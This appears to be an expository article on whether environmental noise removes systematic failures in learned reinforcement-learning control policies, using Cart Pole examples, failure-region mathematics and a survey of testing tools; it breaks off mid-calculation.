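# Does adding noise to the environment remove the systematic failures of learned control policies?

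## What are systematic failures, and what kinds of noise can be added?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to control something by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on what the program currently observes. The rule is usually stored in a neural network. Engineers have trained policies to play video games, land simulated spacecraft and move robot arms. Even good policies sometimes fail, and many of their failures recur in the same recognisable situations. An obvious remedy to try is adding noise, or random disturbances, to the environment in which the policy learns or acts. Whether this removes the failures depends a good deal on what counts as a systematic failure and on the kind of noise added.

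### A cart, a pole and a policy

Cart Pole is the usual small example. A cart slides along a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top, and the policy has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. In the standard software version, the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At every step, the policy must push in one direction or the other with a fixed force, and it earns a reward of 1. Each run from a starting situation, called an episode, ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. An episode is a success if it reaches step 500 and a failure if it ends earlier.

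The transition probability $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that an environment moves to state $s'$ if the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Cart Pole's physics is deterministic, so for each state and action, exactly one next state has probability 1. In the standard version, only the starting state is random, and the software draws each of its four numbers uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05.

If the policy is also deterministic, it always takes the same action in the same state. The starting state then determines the first action, which determines the second state, and so on. A rerun from the same start repeats every push, and the pole falls at the same step. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) makes the general point that, with nothing random, every run of a policy yields exactly the same return, which is the total reward of an episode. This is still true if the only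 randomness is in states the policy never reaches. Some policies output probabilities and sample their actions from them, but a tester can turn the sampling off, as Flageat and colleagues do for one of their algorithms.

### Failure probability and failure regions

A convenient notation comes from Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They write the outcome of an episode as $c(x,Z)$, which equals 1 if the episode ends in failure and 0 if it does not. Here $x$ is the starting situation, meaning the initial state together with the settings of the environment, and $Z$ collects every other source of randomness in the policy and the environment. The tester can choose $x$ but neither sees nor controls $Z$. The failure probability of a starting situation is then

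$$p(x) = \Pr[c(x,Z) = 1],$$

and the failure region at a threshold $\tau$ is the set of starting situations that exceed it:

$$F_\tau = \{x : p(x) > \tau\}.$$

If nothing is random, $p(x)$ is either 0 or 1 and the threshold hardly matters, since $F_{0.01}$ and $F_{0.99}$ are the same set. With noise, the two sets can differ greatly, so a claim that a failure region has shrunk means little without a stated threshold.

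The overall failure rate is the average of $p(x)$ over starting situations, so it doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in a few starts or spread evenly across all of them. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran a Cart Pole policy from 100,000 random starts and counted 226 failures, a rate of 0.226%. (They retrained until they had a policy with at least one failure and fewer than 500, so the figure is no guide to Cart Pole policies in general.) A policy could have that rate because it fails every time from 0.226% of starts and never from the rest, or because it fails with probability 0.00226 from every start. If a tester reruns a failed episode from the same start, the first kind of policy always fails again, while the second fails again about once in 442 tries.

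Lin and colleagues ran every test under one fixed random seed, the number from which software generates its "random" draws. This made execution deterministic, so their policy had bad starts, positions from which it failed every time. These lay towards the left of the range of starting positions. The team also verified that some sequence of pushes could keep the pole up even from the most difficult starts in the range, so the failures were due to the policy.

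Safety engineers made a similar distinction long before anyone applied it to neural networks. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines a systematic failure as one that "consistently occurs under particular conditions of handling, storage or use". Engineers can reproduce such a failure by applying the same conditions again, but a note adds that "not all reproducible failures are systematic". The note matters for reinforcement learning because every failure in a deterministic simulator is reproducible, even an isolated one whose neighboring starts all succeed. For policies, a systematic failure here must therefore recur on reruns and be predictable from a stated condition on the situation, such as "the cart starts far to the left and is moving left". The isolated failure also recurs, but it does not count as systematic until somebody finds a condition that covers it.

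An incidental failure comes from an unlucky draw of $Z$, and a rerun from the same $x$ will probably succeed. The closest engineering concept is the random hardware failure, which *Failures and Failure Classification* (Lundteigen and Rausand) defines as a failure that occurs at a random time because the hardware has degraded. The two are similar only in their timing, since a policy does not wear out.

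Outside a simulator, the same starting condition may lead to failure on some attempts and not others, because no physical robot repeats itself exactly. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) tested a physical robot arm controlled by $\pi_{0.5}$, a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In a task with cups, 14 of 22 attempts failed, and all 14 began from one arrangement of the objects, so a single simple condition covers every failure. For that arrangement, $p(x)$ is presumably somewhat below 1. How far below depends on how many of the eight successes also began from it.

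### Kinds of noise

Start noise is randomness in the starting state only. Cart Pole already draws its starting values at random from within ±0.05, and a user can increase the noise by widening that range to, say, ±0.1. The rest of the episode runs as deterministically as before.

Step noise acts at every step, either on the action or on the environment's response. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, a benchmark that adds randomness to Atari video games, give a formula for noise on the action:

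$$P_{AD}(s'|s,a) = \sum_{\tilde a} C(\tilde a|a)\,P(s'|s,\tilde a).$$

$C(\tilde a|a)$ is the probability that the environment executes $\tilde a$ when the policy chose $a$. If Cart Pole replaced one push in ten with the result of a coin flip, $C$ would assign 0.95 to the intended push and 0.05 to the opposite one. Sticky actions, where the environment sometimes repeats the previous action, are also a form of action noise. Noise in the environment's response does not change the action. In a modified version of Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks out blocks, the ball has a 0.15 probability of bouncing off a block without destroying it, whatever the player does.

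Observation noise corrupts the policy's view of the state without changing the true state. A common method is to add a small random number, drawn from a bell curve, to each number the policy receives. *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning* (Khraishi and Okhrati, 2023) includes this method among several others. Suppose the pole stands upright but the sensor reports a lean of one degree. The policy pushes the real cart to correct the lean, so the noise changes later true states.

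Layout randomisation varies the level, the map or the physical parameters between episodes. In Cart Pole, for example, the pole's length or the cart's mass could change each time. In simulation, Ahmed and colleagues moved every movable object by up to 12 or 13 centimetres and rotated it by up to 45 degrees. With these changes, $\pi_{0.5}$ failed in 120 of the first 400 attempts.

In the notation above, start noise and layout randomisation determine which $x$ comes up. Step noise and observation noise enter $Z$, so they change $p(x)$.

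The STORI taxonomy uses a somewhat different division, with five types. Two are the forms of step noise just described. A third is concept drift, in which the rules change over time, for instance when a game switches after 300 steps to a version that hides part of the information. The other two concern what the policy can see. In one, the screen contains the needed information but the learner has to work it out from pixels; in the other, something essential is missing, such as half of a boxing ring. Neither type has to involve chance. If half the screen is covered in the same way on every rerun, a deterministic policy that loses because of it will lose identically each time. The taxonomy has no separate type for start noise.

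These distinctions matter because different kinds of noise can affect the same policy very differently. Flageat and colleagues measured how far a policy's return typically falls from its own median across runs. For a simulated four-legged robot trained with the algorithm TD3, the drop was 0.7 with noise in the initial state, 108 with action noise and 144 with observation noise. For a simulated two-legged runner, it was 100 with initial-state noise, 139 with action noise and 230 with observation noise. According to *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Glossop and colleagues found in 2022 that noise in the dynamics and the observations did much more damage on Cart Pole than noise in the actions. Barsainyan and colleagues warn that robustness to sticky actions does not guarantee robustness to other disturbances.

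### Random noise and chosen disturbance

The environment draws all of this noise without regard to whether it causes harm, whereas an adversary picks the most harmful disturbance. Suppose exactly one in a million equally likely sequences of disturbances makes the pole fall. Then $p(x)$ is one in a million under random noise, but an adversary who can choose the sequence causes a failure every time. Random noise averages $c(x,z)$ over $z$, while an adversary maximises it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) therefore separates searching for a disturbance that causes a failure from estimating the probability of failure, which requires a probability model of the disturbances.

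The difference between random noise and chosen disturbances also matters in training. *Physics-model-guided Worst-case Sampling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that Cart Pole policies failed in a much smaller share of test episodes when their training episodes began from deliberately bad states rather than uniformly random ones. So good results with chosen disturbances are not evidence for random noise, nor are bad results with random noise evidence against chosen disturbances. An opponent in a game is also an adversary, so exploitability, the amount an opponent gains by choosing the best response to a fixed policy, needs separate treatment.

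### Three questions about noise

"Does noise help?" combines three questions: how noise affects a fixed policy, how it affects training, and what testing with it reveals. An invented example shows how the answers can differ. A Cart Pole policy brakes too late whenever the cart starts near the left end and moves outward, so $p(x)=1$ for such a start. Noise is then added by reversing 5% of pushes at random.

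If noise is added while the policy stays fixed, a wrong push occasionally brakes the cart in time, and the failure probability $p(x)$ drops to, say, 0.8. If the same noise had been present in training, it might have pushed the cart into the left end often enough for the learner to discover early braking, and the resulting policy might have $p(x)=0$ once the noise is off. A tester who runs the original policy once from $x$ with the noise on has a one in five chance of seeing a success, and may then wrongly conclude that the fault is gone, even though the policy hasn't changed.

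Published experiments address different questions and are easy to misread. Khraishi and Okhrati add noise during training and test without it. For the SAC algorithm on a simulated humanoid, very slight observation noise raised the average return from 4,072 to 5,464. This was the best of many settings, though, and a higher return does not necessarily mean fewer failures. Flageat and colleagues use the same noise in training and evaluation, so their figures combine its effect on learning with its effect on the finished policy.

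*Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark with software modules that corrupt observations, actions or the environment, includes tests of noise added to an already trained policy and of noise added during training. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews it. Observation and action noise lowered the return of a policy that had trained without noise. Reward noise, applied only in training, produced policies that beat the baseline in noise-free evaluation. As the review points out, the reward result compares differently trained policies. It does not measure how a fixed policy copes with noise, because a policy that no longer learns does not use the reward.

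### Why noise might help, and why it might not

The argument for adding noise is that a deterministic failure depends on the same states occurring in the same order, and a few random pushes are enough to break the sequence. A cart that used to leave the track at the same step every time will now sometimes stay on it. Another reason to add noise during training, and Khraishi and Okhrati's motivation, is that it encourages exploration and makes the training data more varied, so the learner practices in situations it would otherwise have missed.

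The argument against noise removing systematic failures is that it does not correct the policy's errors. If a policy pushes the wrong way near the left end of the track, it will do so whenever the cart gets there. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, describes such a failure as related "in a deterministic way to a certain cause" that can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. Adding random pushes after training does not change the policy's design, and may even carry the cart to the left end from starts that used to be safe.

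*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) provides some similar evidence. Yu and Qiu ran 320 episodes on a low-cost robot arm with noisy actuators, slack joints and control delays. They could still sort the failures into a few familiar kinds, including loops in which the arm repeats a useless movement. However, they defined the categories themselves, and a recognisable type of failure is weaker evidence of systematic failure than one that can be predicted from the starting situation.

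## How are the situations in which a policy fails found and described?

A failure counts as systematic only if a stated condition predicts it, so testers have to find the condition and measure how well it predicts failure. They usually settle for a loose condition, which is a simple, permissive description. For example, "the cart starts near the left end of the track" may cover most of a policy's failures, along with many starts from which the pole stays up.

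### Loose conditions and exact boundaries

In a very small environment, a tester can find the exact boundary between the starts that fail and the starts that succeed. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) maps policies that try to reach a goal square in a 12 × 12 grid. For a deterministic policy, each of the 144 squares has one arrow pointing to the agent's next square, and following the arrows from any square shows where the agent ends up. For one badly learned goal, the grid splits into several regions whose arrows never lead to it, so the map shows every failing start. A tester can't list every failing start for Cart Pole, where a start consists of four continuous numbers.

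When the environment is noisy, defining an exact boundary also requires a threshold. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) places the boundary where the expected success rate is 50%, which is the edge of $F_{0.5}$ in the notation used earlier. Kim's experiments mapped the failures of a scripted robot-arm controller, but the definition also applies to learned policies.

A condition is necessary for failure if every failing start meets it, and sufficient if every start that meets it fails. In a deterministic environment, an exact boundary between failing and successful starts gives a condition that is both. A loose condition is usually neither, since a few failing starts don't meet it and most of the starts that do may succeed. It is still informative if starts that meet it fail much more often than starts that don't.

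### Coverage and precision

Two numbers describe how good a condition is. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall under it, and precision is the failure rate among the situations that meet it. Suppose a condition $A$ takes in a share $q$ of all starting situations, and the policy's overall failure rate is $r$. Then

$$\text{coverage}(A) = \frac{E[p(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{x \in A\}]}{r}, \qquad \text{precision}(A) = E[p(x) \mid x \in A] = \frac{\text{coverage}(A)\cdot r}{q}.$$

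A necessary condition for failure has 100% coverage, and a sufficient one has 100% precision. Either is easy to achieve alone. "The cart starts somewhere on the track" covers every failure, but its precision is only the overall failure rate. In a deterministic simulator, a condition that specifies the exact coordinates of one failing start has 100% precision but covers almost none of the failures. The definitions of coverage and precision use $p(x)$, so they also apply to noisy environments, although noise can change both values.

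The Cart Pole policy that Lin and colleagues tested failed in 226 of 100,000 random episodes. A hypothetical condition might cover 10% of the starting situations and 80% of the failures (both percentages are invented). About 10,000 of the episodes would meet it, and 181 of those would fail, a precision of 1.8%. Among the other 90,000 episodes, 45 would fail, or 0.05%. An episode that meets the condition is 36 times as likely to fail as one that does not, but the policy succeeds in more than 98% of the episodes that meet it. A tester who saw ten successes in ten such starts would learn very little about how well the condition predicts failure.

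Tightening the condition typically raises precision and lowers coverage. If a narrower version included 1% of situations and half of the 226 failures, its precision would be 11.3%, but it would miss the other 113 failures. An engineer deciding where to retrain the policy may want high coverage, while someone who pays for each test on a physical robot will probably prefer precision.

Accuracy, the share of episodes that a rule classifies correctly, is useless here because a rule that never predicts failure would be right for 99.774% of the Cart Pole episodes. Analysts in other fields have the same problem in scenario discovery, where they run a simulation many times and look for the inputs that lead to bad outcomes. According to *REDS* (2019), these analysts end up with a model that is a box, meaning a range for each of several inputs, and they judge it by coverage and density (another name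 for precision).

The most common method for finding such boxes is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). It starts with a box around all the data and repeatedly removes a small percentage of the points from an edge, so that bad outcomes make up a growing share of the points that remain. The analyst chooses a trade-off between coverage and density by deciding when to stop. Decision trees are the main alternative. According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), trees often achieve better coverage and density, but they may need too many separate regions for anyone to make sense of the result. A description made of 200 small boxes is hard to reason about even if it is very accurate, which is a good argument for loose conditions in general.

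### Relaxing the failure criterion

A tester can also loosen the criterion for failure without changing how the situations are described, for example by lowering the threshold $\tau$. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, ran each starting situation ten times in their two non-deterministic simulators and counted it as a failure if the estimated failure probability exceeded 0.5. A start that failed five times out of ten therefore counted as a pass, but would have counted as a failure with a threshold of 0.1. The failure region at that lower threshold would have been at least as large as the one at 0.5.

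The other way is to include near misses, which helps when real failures are too rare to learn from. In a simplified version of Biagiola and Tonella's experiments, only 17 training failures remained for a car-parking task and 13 for a driving task. Biagiola and Tonella replaced the pass-or-fail label with a continuous measure of how close each episode came to failing. For driving, they used the car's greatest distance from the centre of the road. For a walking humanoid robot, they used how close its abdomen height came to the limits that define a fall. For parking, they used the length of the episode, reasoning that a long episode indicates a struggle.

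Near misses supply far more data than failures, but they are useful only if they happen in the same situations as failures. A long parking episode, for example, might come from a cautious policy that is in no danger of hitting anything. Cart Pole's ordinary reward can't be used to identify near misses, because every successful episode scores 500 however far the pole leaned. A tester would have to record something else, such as the pole's largest angle.

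### Guessing the condition from the task

The easiest way to find a loose condition is to look at the task itself. Lin and colleagues argue that policies tend to fail where the task is hardest, and that a person can often tell where that is without running anything. They listed guesses for nine common test environments. For Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to touch down on a pad, the guess was "higher initial velocity". For Bipedal Walker it was larger obstacles, and for the driving simulator CARLA it was more vehicles on the road. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, so the hardest start should be standing still near the bottom.

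Prior Random Testing (PRT) tries the guessed region early but also spreads its tests over the whole range of starts. In one dimension, it puts each new test as far as possible from the earlier ones. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 1 and there are already tests at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The middle of the widest gap, 0.5, is 0.2 from the nearest tests, while the edge at 1 is 0.3 from the nearest test, so the next test goes to 1 and the one after that to 0.5. Tests at the edges tend to come early, which suits tasks whose hardest starts are extreme.

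Finding the emptiest spot in many dimensions at once is computationally very hard, so PRT builds each test one coordinate at a time:

1. It finds the dimension with the largest gap, relative to that dimension's range, and chooses a value in the gap.
2. It keeps only the earlier tests that are close to this value in that dimension. With $N$ earlier tests and $M$ dimensions, it keeps a fraction of about $N^{-1/M}$, which for 10,000 tests of Cart Pole's four numbers is a tenth.
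3. It looks for the largest gap among the remaining tests in the remaining dimensions, and repeats until every coordinate has a value.

PRT adds a little randomness to the computed test points, and a confidence setting controls how much. If the hardest starts are in the middle of the range, as in Mountain Car, a final step swaps the middle with the edges. PRT does not use rewards or the results of earlier tests, so its advantage over purely random testing can only come from the guess and the even spacing.

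Lin and colleagues compared PRT with random testing and four more elaborate methods on four policies. The table gives the number of tests before the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Task | Failures per 100,000 random tests | PRT | Random testing | Best of the four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 226 | 62.65 | 491.5 | 657.5 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 70.15 | 532.8 | 566.9 |
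| Mountain Car | 56 | 444.3 | 2,177.1 | 96.0 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 524.9 | 1,261.3 | 1,116.6 |

The random-testing figures roughly match those expected from the failure rates. For Cart Pole, the expected number is about 442 tests, though the measured number can vary considerably with 20 repetitions. PRT needed about an eighth as many tests as random testing for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Its lead was smaller for Humanoid, a walking robot whose starting state is described by 47 numbers, where its results were not statistically distinguishable from those of two of the elaborate methods.

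Several of those methods use the reward to choose what to test next, which explains much of the pattern. In Cart Pole, where all successes have the same reward, the reward-guided method MDPFuzz needed 2,341 tests, almost five times as many as random testing. In Mountain Car, where low-reward starts surround the failing ones, MDPFuzz needed only 96.

In Mountain Car, Lin and colleagues expected failures around a position of −0.5 and a velocity of 0, but found them near a position of −0.3, a fifth of the permitted range away. PRT still needed only about a fifth as many tests as random testing. A loose condition can be useful even if it is wrong about the centre of a failure region, provided it is broad enough or the tester keeps searching elsewhere.

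The Cart Pole guess was also imperfect, because it treated both ends of the track alike, although this policy's failures were all towards the left. Some of them were around a position of −0.9 and a velocity of zero, so "higher initial velocity" alone would not have covered them. The difficulty of a task depends on its physics, which is symmetrical in Cart Pole, but a policy's faults also depend on what it happened to learn.

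All of these tests used the fixed random seed described earlier, so Lin and colleagues never compared a noisy environment with a noise-free one. Their results are good evidence that failures cluster in predictable places when nothing is random, but the tests could not show whether noise would shrink, blur or move those clusters.

### Blocks, strips and points

How well a simple condition can describe a policy's failures depends on the shape of the failure region. Software testers call the pattern a block if the failing inputs form a solid cluster, a strip if they form a narrow band, and a point pattern if they are scattered. A loose condition suits a block. It can also suit a strip that follows a simple rule, such as a heavy lean combined with a high speed. For scattered points, any simple condition that covers most of the failures must also include most of the input space, so its precision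 falls to about the overall failure rate.

Lin and colleagues looked at the failure patterns in Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car. They trained three policies for each task, using eight learning algorithms in all, then generated up to 100,000 tests per task and plotted the failures. In every task, some failures formed blocks that matched the guesses, while others were scattered points that did not. The blocks appeared in similar places for different algorithms, which suggests that much of the pattern comes from the task. They left out Humanoid because even two values for each of its 47 numbers would give about 140 trillion combinations.

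The evidence for blocks is visual, since Lin and colleagues did not calculate what share of the failures their guesses covered. It is also unclear how many of the scattered points are isolated, because Cart Pole has four dimensions, and a thin sheet or a tiny block in that space can look like a few isolated points in a sample.

Coverage is also difficult to measure because the only known failures are those that some test has found. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) ran random testing and five automated methods for 12 hours each on three tasks. They counted a failure only if a second, more robust policy succeeded from the same start, which ruled out impossible situations. MDPFuzz, one of the five, found the most failures on every task, though on Mountain Car it found only slightly more than random testing (5,861 against 5,731).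 In simulated driving, it found 291 failures against 157 for random testing, but when the failures were grouped by how the car behaved, MDPFuzz's fell into 2 groups, compared with about 6 for random testing.

The methods also found failures from starts that overlapped very little. Kang and colleagues conclude that each method explores a different region. They may be right, but two methods that pick different points in the same region will also have no starts in common. Either way, a team that measures coverage only against failures from one directed search may get a figure close to 100% simply because the search kept returning to one cluster.

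A random sample avoids this bias. If 181 of 226 randomly found failures meet a condition, the condition covers an estimated 80% of failures, with a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. The tester should choose the condition using one set of failures and measure its coverage on another, since a condition chosen to fit one set will cover that set well.

### Rules learned from failed episodes

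A tester can collect failures and use a program to find what they have in common. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) does this with a tool called STARLA. It works with policies that assign each action a Q-value, an estimate of the total reward that will follow. STARLA sorts Q-values into buckets of equal width and treats two states as the same "abstract state" if their Q-values fall in the same bucket for every action. With a width of 1, Q-values of 41.2 and 41.9 for the same action share a bucket, while 42.1 falls into the next. For Cart Pole, this width reduced about 250,000 recorded states to 1,035 abstract ones. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the most promising candidates, then searched for failing episodes. Finally, a decision tree learned to separate failing from successful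 episodes by which abstract states occurred in them.

The resulting rules had a median precision of 98.75% and a median coverage (also called recall) of 98.90% for Cart Pole, and 96.25% and 93% for Mountain Car. One Cart Pole rule predicts failure for episodes that contain abstract states 12 and 23 but never state 5. Zolfagharian and colleagues checked which physical situations these states represent. In states 12 and 23, the cart is close to the right border and the pole leans strongly to the right, so the policy has to push right to keep the pole up and drives the cart off the track. In state 5, the cart is towards the right but still has room to recover.

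These figures are much higher than we should expect in use, because half of the episodes in the data were failures. A precision of 98.75% and a coverage of 98.90% on such data imply that the rules wrongly flag about 1.25% of successful episodes. At that rate, for a policy that fails in 0.226% of episodes, false alarms would greatly outnumber real failures and precision would drop to about 15%. The policies in the STARLA experiments failed more often than that, so this calculation is only an illustration, but the same problem affects any precision figure from balanced data. The tree may also have partly learned to distinguish the sources of the episodes, because the failing ones came from the genetic search and the successful ones from random runs.

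STARLA's rules also describe states that occur during an episode, not the starting situation. By the time the cart is near the border with the pole leaning outward, the failure is almost complete, and the rule does not identify which starting situations lead there. Such rules are better suited to monitoring a policy while it runs. A follow-up paper, *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023), used similar abstract states to predict safety violations about halfway through an episode.

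### Predictors learned from the training log

Training produces a large record of failures. Biagiola and Tonella's tool, Indago, uses the log of starting situations and outcomes to train a small neural network that predicts failure from the starting situation alone, an idea Uesato and colleagues had proposed earlier. Indago then searches for changes to the starting situations that raise the predicted risk, and runs only the riskiest ones in the simulator. A policy almost always fails early in training, so Biagiola and Tonella discarded the earliest 10% to 50% of the log, depending on the task.

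On episodes held back for testing, the predictor had a precision of 24% and a coverage of 17% for parking, 62% and 48% for the humanoid, and 25% and 12% for driving. These results are worse than STARLA's, but the task is harder because the prediction is made before the episode begins and failures are rare in the data. In the later part of the parking log, only around 3% of episodes were failures, so a precision of 24% is a large improvement on chance. Using this predictor, Indago found 50% more failures than the earlier method, which picks the riskiest-looking start from a large random batch. Biagiola and Tonella favoured precision over coverage because reliable predictions matter more to the search than a complete list of failures.

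Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, use more of the log. Their tool trains a world model, a neural network that predicts step by step how the environment and the policy will behave, and then plays out imagined episodes from a proposed start $c$. The risk score is

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_t e_{k,t}\,\hat y_{k,t},$$

where $K$ is the number of imagined episodes, $e_{k,t}$ is the predicted probability that episode $k$ ends at step $t$, and $\hat y_{k,t}$ is the model's failure prediction for that step. The score only ranks starts and is not a calibrated failure probability, because Xu and colleagues trained the model on an artificially high share of failures.

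The area under the precision–coverage curve, roughly the average precision across all levels of coverage, summarises the results. A random ranking would score the same as the failure rate. For parking, where the failure rate was 1.4%, DreamTest scored 0.120 and the best older predictor scored 0.061. The scores were 0.198 and 0.177 for the humanoid (failure rate 6.6%), and 0.422 and 0.304 for driving (12.8%). In 50 simulator runs, the best versions of DreamTest found failures that were not already in the log, on average 14.5 for parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 for driving. Random testing found fewer than one for parking and driving, and at most four for the humanoid.

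The imagined episodes mattered much more for driving than for the humanoid. Using the outcomes recorded in the log, Xu and colleagues found that a simple classifier given the same model's representation of the start, without the imagined episodes, did almost as well for the humanoid but less than half as well for driving. The humanoid's initial posture and speed largely determine whether it falls, whereas a car's success or failure depends on a long interaction with the road. A short description of the start may therefore be a reasonable way to predict failures in balancing tasks but a poor one in driving.

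DreamTest also shows that high precision can come with very low coverage. When Xu and colleagues combined it with a genetic search for driving, the policy failed in about 37 of the 50 proposed tests, but 33 of those failures exactly repeated ones in the log because the search had stayed on one dangerous stretch of road. Neither DreamTest nor Indago describes the failure conditions in words, so an engineer still has to look through the high-scoring starts and work out what they share, or fit a box to them.

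### Labels that no longer hold

A training log records how earlier versions of the policy did, and the finished policy may behave differently. Xu and colleagues checked this by rerunning logged starts with the final policy. The outcome changed for 2.0% of the parking starts, 7.9% of the humanoid starts and 10.0% of the driving starts. Most logged episodes were successes, so these overall percentages are low even though many recorded failures changed. The counts imply that about 60% of the recorded failures for parking, 59% for the humanoid and 38% for driving became successes.

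Further training explains some of this, and so does the random exploration that policies do while they learn, which can cause a failure that the finished policy would avoid. But many successes also became failures. For the humanoid, 439 failures became successes and 406 successes became failures, leaving the overall failure rate almost unchanged. An improving policy should turn many more failures into successes than successes into failures. The near balance is closer to what chance would produce if many starts had failure probabilities far from both 0 and 1, and Biagiola and Tonella describe the humanoid simulator as non-deterministic. However, forgetting during training could produce a similar pattern, and Xu and colleagues reran each start only once, so their counts cannot be used to tell chance from forgetting.

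## What does noise do to a failure region?

Suppose a tester maps the starting states from which a policy fails, then adds noise without retraining the policy. The policy still makes the same choice in every state, so its failures can only change because the noise brings it into different states. Start noise changes the state once, before the first action, and its exact effect on the failures can be found with a short calculation. Step noise keeps changing the state throughout the episode, and its effect depends on the kind of mistake the policy makes.

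### Start noise moves failures to other starts

Assume that everything after the start is deterministic, as it was when Lin and colleagues ran every test under one random seed. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the policy fails from $x$ and 0 if it succeeds. A tester aims for the start $x$, but the environment delivers $x+\sigma Z$, where $Z$ is a draw from the standard bell curve (one draw for each coordinate) and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The failure probability for a tester who aims at $x$ is then

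$$p_\sigma(x) = E[f(x+\sigma Z)] = \int f(x+\sigma z)\,\varphi(z)\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the bell curve. In words, $p_\sigma(x)$ is the average of $f$ over the neighbourhood of $x$. It is close to 1 deep inside a large failure region, close to 0 far away from it, and somewhere in between near the boundary.

To see whether this averaging reduces failure overall, add up $p_\sigma(x)$ over all the starts a tester might aim for, and exchange the order of the two integrals:

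$$\int p_\sigma(x)\,dx = \int \varphi(z)\left[\int f(x+\sigma z)\,dx\right]dz = \int \varphi(z)\,V\,dz = V.$$

The inner integral equals $V$, the volume of the original failure region, for every $z$, because a fixed displacement shifts the region without changing its size. So noise doesn't change the total amount of failure. Heat spreads along a very long rod in the same way. The hot patch cools and the metal around it warms, but the total heat stays constant.

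The argument requires a space of starts without edges and a failure region of finite volume. The noise can have any distribution, not just a bell curve, as long as it is the same at every intended start. If a tester's intended starts are spread evenly over such a space, start noise doesn't change the overall failure rate.

This noise also doesn't change which starts make the policy fail. If the simulator logs the actual start of each run, the tester will find the same failing starts as before, and each will still fail every time. The failure region looks blurred only when the tester maps results by intended start. That is a limitation on a physical robot, where the person setting out the objects may know their positions only to within a centimetre, but in simulation the tester can avoid it by reading the log.

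### A worked example on a line

Take a start that consists of one number, and a policy that fails exactly when $|x| \le 1$. With start noise,

$$p_\sigma(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1-x}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-1-x}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve is below $t$. At the centre of the region this equals $2\Phi(1/\sigma)-1$. The table shows how the centre and two versions of the failure region change as the noise grows.

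| $\sigma$ | Failure probability at the centre | $F_{0.5}$ | $F_{0.01}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | within 1 of the centre | within 1 of the centre |
| 0.5 | 95% | within 1.00 | within 2.16 |
| 1 | 68% | within 0.93 | within 3.33 |
| 2 | 38% | empty | within 5.62 |
| 4 | 20% | empty | within 9.87 |

With $\sigma=2$, the failure region disappears at a threshold of 0.5 but is more than five times as wide as before at a threshold of 0.01. The policy is the same in both cases, and the total amount of failure is the same in every row.

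Noise also changes how well a condition describes the failures. Without noise, the exact description $|x| \le 1$ has 100% coverage and 100% precision, while the loose condition $|x| \le 2$ has 100% coverage and 50% precision. Now set $\sigma=0.5$ and let the intended starts be uniform over a wide range. The amount of failure that leaks out past $|x|=1$ is

$$2\int_1^\infty p_\sigma(x)\,dx \approx 2\sigma\varphi(0) \approx 0.40,$$

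out of a total of 2. The coverage of the exact description therefore falls from 100% to about 80%, and so does its precision, because the condition and the original failure region are the same size. The loose condition keeps 99.6% coverage and a precision of about 50%, so it has lost almost nothing.

The loose condition does so well because its edge lies two noise widths beyond the region's edge, and a displacement that large is rare. With $\sigma=1$ the margin is only one noise width, and coverage falls to 92% for the loose condition and 61% for the exact one. With $\sigma=4$ even the loose condition covers only 38% of the failures. A tester who expects start noise can therefore use it to set the margin, and about $2\sigma$ around the known failures is enough in this example. Locating the boundary to within a fraction of $\sigma$ is wasted effort once the noise is on.

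The noise limits how sharp any boundary can be. If aiming for one start fails with probability $p$, then aiming for a start at distance $\delta$ fails with probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\delta/\sigma)$. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) gives this bound for classifiers, and it comes from the certificates in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). For example, if the failure probability is 84% at one start, it is at least 50% at every start within $\sigma$ of it, whatever the shape of the failure region.

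### Edges and uneven starts

In real tests, failures often lie next to the edge of the test range. Lin and colleagues drew Cart Pole starting positions from −0.9 to 0.9, and some of their policy's failures were at about −0.9. Near an edge, the result depends on how the software handles a starting position that the noise has pushed out of range.

Suppose the range runs from 0 to 10, the policy fails between 0 and 1, and the intended starts are uniform, so the failure rate without noise is 10%. With $\sigma=1$ the rate becomes:

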